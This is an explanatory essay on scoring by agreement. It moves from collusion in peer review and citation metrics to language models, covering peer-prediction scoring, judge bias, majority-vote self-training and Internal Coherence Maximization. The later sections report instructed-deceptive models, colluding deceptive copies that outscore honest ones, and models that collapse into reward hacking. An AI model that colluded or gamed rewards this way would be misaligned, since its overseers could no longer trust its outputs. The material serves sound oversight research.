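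*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tests whether organisers could find collusion rings from bids and authorship alone. There is no reliable record of how real colluders behave, so the researchers added artificial rings to two realistic sets of bids and ran several established detection programs. Honest reviewers in the same specialty also bid for each other's papers, which makes them look like a ring. Every program missed some rings that were larger than any honest group with a similar density of bids. The researchers conclude that organisers also need other data, such as reviewers' publication histories.

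*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) proposes looking at results instead of bids, by removing a suspicious group's reviews and measuring how much the outcome changes. The method needs an honest majority, because a ring that dominates the pool determines what counts as normal. In simulations, Community Notes' filter failed for a similar reason once hostile raters could change the verdicts it relied on. The collusion study also assumes that colluders have similar academic backgrounds, and it tests only artificial manipulation.

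Organisers can make collusion less rewarding, without having to identify colluders, by assigning papers partly at random. If no reviewer has more than a 50% chance of getting any particular paper and the assignments are independent, two people who plan to review each other's papers will both get them at most 25% of the time. However, some papers will go to less suitable reviewers.

### Scoring reviewers by agreement

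Conferences and funders could also score reviewers by how often they agree with fellow reviewers or with the final decision. In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed a system for allocating telescope time in which applicants rank each other's proposals. An applicant's own proposal would move up if their rankings agreed with the group's. This bonus is meant to stop applicants from marking down strong rivals. The US National Science Foundation tried a version of the system in one engineering programme in 2013.

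Such a bonus may well make people read more carefully. The students at EPFL who earned credit for matching each other's less common marks became more accurate. Their teachers could check this because they knew the right answers to the quizzes, but a research funder doesn't know which proposals are best. If reviewers in a funding trial agree more, they may be judging better or guessing the consensus better.

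A reviewer who correctly disagrees can do badly under these rules. Suppose a paper has a fatal but subtle flaw that each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing. Reviewers recommend rejection if they notice it and acceptance if they don't, and the majority decides. One reviewer has found the flaw and wants to maximise their agreement score.

| Recommendation | Chance of matching a given fellow reviewer | Chance of matching the decision |
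|---|---|---|
| Reject | 30% | 51% |
| Accept | 70% | 91% |

Both rules reward the reviewer for keeping quiet. Discussion can reverse this if reviewers are allowed to revise their recommendations. If the reviewer explains the flaw and nobody else would have raised it, rejecting becomes the better choice under either rule once each colleague who missed the flaw has more than a 57% chance of being convinced. An error in a proof may be convincing enough to meet that threshold, but a doubt about whether an experiment measures the right thing often isn't.

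Agreement scores could also reward collusion. If two of a paper's three reviewers belong to a ring, they agree with each other and decide the outcome, while the honest reviewer appears unreliable. If the conference then gives higher-scoring reviewers more weight the next year, the ring gains influence.

Even without collusion, the final decision is an unreliable standard for scoring reviewers. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 43 of them. A reviewer who matched every decision of one committee would have matched the other only 74% of the time. Each person also reviews only a few papers per conference, which may be too few to tell better reviewers from worse ones. In the peer-grading example, five essays were barely enough to tell a better grader from a worse one.

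Organisers could instead use spot checks, as in peer grading, with a senior reviewer judging whether the claims in a random sample of reviews are correct. A reviewer who finds a real flaw would then get credit even if both colleagues missed it.

### The informal judgments that metrics replace

Defenders of citation measures can point out that committees without them don't necessarily read more carefully, and may instead rely on a famous name, a well-known university or a friend's recommendation, which are also proxies. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the other author's name.

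A citation count doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion of the author, and outsiders can examine how it arose. Clarivate could detect the two-year concentration in the stacking cases because the citations were on record, whereas a private word to a committee member leaves no record. Koltun and Hafner's results also show that a better count can stay predictive, since h-frac predicted awards five years ahead about as well in 2014 as it had in 1994.

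This evidence supports using citations as a check on personal impressions, but it doesn't show that citations identify good research better than experts who read the work. Fame can attract citations as well as favourable reviews, and awards partly reflect the same informal judgments that metrics are meant to improve on. Garfield himself wrote that the impact factor should accompany informed peer review, not replace it. A funder could test the stronger claim by having two panels rank the same applicants, giving citation counts to only one panel, and later comparing both rankings with how well the applicants' findings replicate.

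## Language models scored and trained on agreement with one another

Language models increasingly give answers that their developers cannot check. Developers often use a second model as a judge, but a strong model can learn to write falsehoods that convince a weaker judge. Several research groups have therefore tried basing scores on agreement, either between different models or among many answers from the same model.

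### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu and colleagues adapt peer prediction to language models. Several participants answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, then estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to write its answer, first without seeing anyone else's answer and then after seeing the answer of another participant (the source). The source earns more if its answer makes the target's easier to predict. Source s receives a total score of

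Sₛ = Σₜ Σⱼ [ln Prⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Prⱼ(Aₜ)],

where the sums run over all targets t and all experts j, and A stands for an answer. If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% unaided and 50% after reading the source's, the source gains ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the source's answer lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The expert first sees a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, and it predicts the full text, including the reasoning.

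In the rolling-circle problem, knowing the right answer makes it easier to foresee the common mistake. An earlier idea was therefore for the organiser to reward participants for predicting others and for not being predicted. Qiu and colleagues discarded this rule because a participant can game it by predicting honestly but answering at random, since nobody can predict a random answer. Under the formula above, a random answer gives the expert no information about the target and earns zero on average.

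### Two theorems about honest answers

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have a common prior about each other's private answers. Under this assumption, honest reporting by everyone is a stable outcome, and no other stable outcome gives any participant a higher expected score. When everyone is honest, the average score from one target is the mutual information between the two private answers, as in Kong and Schoenebeck's payments for graders.

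"Honest" here means reporting one's private answer, which may be wrong. The theorem also allows ties, since the mutual information and the scores would stay the same if every model swapped "true" and "false" and the experts accounted for the swap.

The second theorem drops the common prior. It assumes instead that the priors of n participants and m experts are independent draws from one population. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be related to another's under any single prior, and L₀ limits how far two priors can differ about an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. If |A| is the number of possible answers, and both m and n are at least

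(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by being the only one to lie.

For a question with four options, if no probability falls below 1%, I₀ + L₀ is at most about 9.2. Setting ε at 0.1 and δ at 5% then requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. An ε of 0.1 is still loose, since two honest graders in the peer-grading example had a mutual information of only 0.066. Far fewer models may be enough in practice, but the main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so only the experiments can support the method at that scale.

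### Experiments with weak experts

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. Each copy had 8 billion parameters, while the expert, SmolLM, had only 0.135 billion. Qiu and colleagues first damaged the 8B model's truthfulness by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using either SmolLM or a 7B model as an ordinary judge.

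This is an impressive result for such a small expert. But three of the four participants were honest, so a deceptive answer usually differed from the others. The experiment doesn't show that the training would work with a dishonest majority.

Another set of experiments tested whether scores could separate honest from deceptive copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. The scores generally separated them better when the expert was smaller relative to the participants. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict the target's answer unaided, whereas a weak one depends on the source, so a misleading source harms the weak expert's prediction more and loses more points.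 They found similar trends with participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

The trend is uneven, though. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 0.5B expert from the same family, 77% with a 1.5B, 44% with a 3B and 74% with a 7B.

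Detecting instructed deception also differs from detecting mistakes. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether individual answers were correct.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency of answers | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
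| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. That doesn't explain the negative values, which mean larger experts tended to give wrong answers higher scores. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation rose to 0.50 overall. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

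A developer therefore has to choose the right expert and the right subject. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers. Those answers provide a check on the choice, but an expert that works well for school mathematics may still be a poor choice for questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Private knowledge, collusion and differing priors

A model with information that no other model has may earn nothing for reporting it, because the information doesn't help predict the others' answers. It can even lose points. Suppose that in the rolling-circle problem the expert gives a probability of 60% to 3, the target's wrong answer. Reading a source that also answers 3 might raise this to 80%, a gain of 0.29, while reading one that correctly answers 4 might lower it to 40%, a loss of 0.41. An ideal expert would account for the chance that others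 still answer 3, but a 0.135B model may not.

Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no model can be sure it alone knows something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, and describe both suggestions as closer to heuristics than robust solutions.

Qiu and colleagues found in their own tests that collusion can succeed. With a 7B expert and four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a 0.36B expert, honest copies scored better when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. The theorems concern models that lie alone and leave out a second signal that models might coordinate on, such as length in the peer-grading example.

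Qiu and colleagues suspect that a small group of models is enough in technical subjects because the models' priors differ less there. Greater differences in priors may explain the weak results outside science and mathematics. A larger group helps in other subjects only if it is diverse, and a hundred models trained on much the same text may add little to what ten provide.

### Models that make the same mistakes

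*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among a second set of 349 models, answering questions that mostly had ten options, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when company and architecture differed.

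Agreement easily exceeds the level expected from random choice, because some wrong options attract people as well as models. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the similarity comes from shared training. Whatever its cause, the similarity is a problem for an organiser who treats agreement as evidence.

If two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, make independent errors, and choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their accuracy stays the same but both are wrong on 20% of questions instead of 9%, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, agreement is less reliable. They are both right on 60% of questions and share a wrong answer on 12%, so an answer they agree on is right 83% of the time. Agreement is still informative, but a shared answer is almost three times as likely to be wrong.

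Shared errors also bias judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge without an answer key overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias using a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Let c be the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over questions, and let e be the value expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Their similarity is

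(c − e)/(1 − e),

which is zero for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

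Some rankings exclude a model from judging itself, but this doesn't remove the bias toward similar models. Methods such as EigenBench that rank models by each other's judgments are exposed to it too. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence just as people come to rely on it more. In training, strong models gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike.

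*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Counting weak models equally with strong ones probably also hurt the vote. An organiser without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best.

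### Majority vote as a reward

Developers can also use agreement among a model's answers to train it. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without the correct answers.

1. The model answers each question 64 times, with some randomness.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the label.
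3. Each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. The first three tests are in mathematics, and GPQA is in science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
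| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large. On MATH-500, the 7B mathematics model scored almost as high as it did when trained on the true answers. After training with this method, its single answers were also more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote, so the method did more than teach the model to reproduce that vote.

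Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit". When the 7B model began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the label even when the label was wrong, so they correctly received a reward of zero.

Even when most rewards are correct, as in that 92%, the positive ones can all go to a wrong answer. Suppose 17 of 100 answers give the same wrong number, five give the right one and 78 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The 78 correctly get no positive reward, but the 17 get the only positive rewards. Scattering helps more directly when it lets the right answer win the vote with a small share. This may be why the gains on GPQA were smaller, since its multiple-choice questions have few wrong options for the votes to scatter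 across.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with better reasoning. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 26% to 71% while the average length of its answers fell by 73%. Before training, the model did almost as badly on the easiest questions as on the hardest, which suggests it was partly learning to finish its answers within the length limit. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also cites work that traces gains from such training to contaminated data or to rewards unrelated to correctness.

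### Full agreement and lower accuracy

A simple example shows how the same reward can fail. A model answers two equally large sets of questions, giving the right answer 60% of the time on each question in the first set and 45% of the time on each in the second. Its wrong answers to any one question are all the same. Training then rewards the right answer throughout the first set and the wrong one throughout the second.

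| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority before training | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy before training | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Agreement with the majority after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after training | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Agreement rises by 42.5 points while accuracy falls by 2.5. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under this reward for agreement, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

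If the wrong answers in the second set were scattered, the right answer would be the most common one there, at 45%, and training would raise accuracy from 52.5% to 100%. Average agreement would start at 52.5%, lower than in the case that ends badly. A developer who watches only agreement can't tell which case applies.

Training on majority answers that are wrong also removes the right answers the model sometimes gave. Before training, someone able to check answers would have a 95% chance of finding a right one among five attempts at a question in the second set, but after training they would never find one.

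### Collapse into a single answer

Real training can end much worse than in this example. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. When trained on two of the three question sets, it roughly matched the best results of training on true answers. When it was trained on the third and hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply.

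The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is the uninformative equilibrium in which graders always say "good", and it earns the highest possible reward. The same thing happened on an easier set of questions after more than two passes through it.

When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which the rewards stopped varying and training no longer changed the model. A large set keeps supplying new questions, so the model can earn more reward by learning to give the same answer to every question. This may also explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, saw steadier results.

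Later experiments found similar failures in other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one combination, a small mathematics model trained on mathematics, stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training. A general model trained on science questions showed the same jump in reward followed by worse performance. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a collapsed model that put the same wrong answer in the final-answer box. Its reasoning remained largely orderly and its performance on other tasks hardly changed, so a developer who read only the reasoning or tested only other skills could miss the failure.

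### Repairs to the voting reward

Shafayat and colleagues tried three fixes. First, they checked accuracy on 1% of the problems, about 174, with known answers, which let them stop training near its best point. Second, they took the labels from the original model's votes and never updated them. This prevented the collapse and worked about as well as updating them. Finally, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, judged either by true accuracy or by the size of the majority. This delayed the collapse, and the model did nearly as well as one trained on all the problems with true answers.

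Fixed labels stop the model from learning to give every question the same answer, but in the two-set example they would still teach it the wrong answers in the second set. Keeping only questions with a majority of at least 58% would remove that set, but it would also keep any question on which the model is confidently wrong.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking the leading answer's share for each question and how often the leader has recently changed. In the example, with 64 answers per question, the less likely answer would initially win the majority vote about 21% of the time in the second set and 5% in the first, so changes of leader would be a useful warning. They would give no warning about a wrong answer that starts with an 80% share.

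Other repairs use more information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases rewards on the whole spread of answers, because a single label doesn't show how close the vote was. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before they count, which can overturn a popular mistake. Tool checking is more promising for shared errors because the check doesn't come from the model's own votes, but it only works on questions a tool can check. *Learning on the Job* (2025) got its best mathematics results with Qwen3-8B by training the model on relevant practice tasks and then adding majority-vote training.

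### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement between the labels of different questions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that best predict each other according to a pretrained model, one that has learned from text but had no further training. For a label set D, it maximises

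U(D) = α Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D),

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, I(D) counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

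Giving every claim the same label makes the labels easy to predict, just as graders who praise everything agree with one another. The contradiction count prevents this, because claims such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. When Wen and colleagues removed this check on a set of paired chatbot responses, the search almost always ended with every claim given the same label.

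| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |

People scored only about 60% on the last task, so the method can bring out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues were sceptical of their own results, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

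They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants. Since model judges favour models similar to themselves, independent human ratings would be stronger evidence, especially on chat and safety, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

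ICM can find only distinctions that the pretrained model already makes readily. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. The model had no information about the researchers' criterion. A more dangerous failure occurs when the model makes another distinction more readily than the one the researchers asked for.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this in several methods that use no labels or only labels from an easier task. They didn't run ICM, but they included a related method that takes less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. Earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one solution,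 chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that followed political leaning more closely than truth.

The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments as on mathematics. One attempted fix combined many predictors and weighted each by whether it agreed with the rest. It helped in some tests but wasn't reliable, as one would expect if most predictors had learned the same irrelevant feature.

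*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) theorizes that coherence can help because the labels that are most coherent under a pretrained model are the simplest explanation, and favoring them guards against overfitting to a small number of true labels. This supports using coherence alongside some true labels. It doesn't imply that the simplest explanation is true when there are no true labels, and political leaning may be simpler for a model than factual accuracy.

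Researchers could run ICM itself on the same political statements. Its contradiction check might not help much, because two opposed claims usually lean in opposite political directions. Labels that match a claim's political leaning could therefore pass the check as easily as labels that match the truth.
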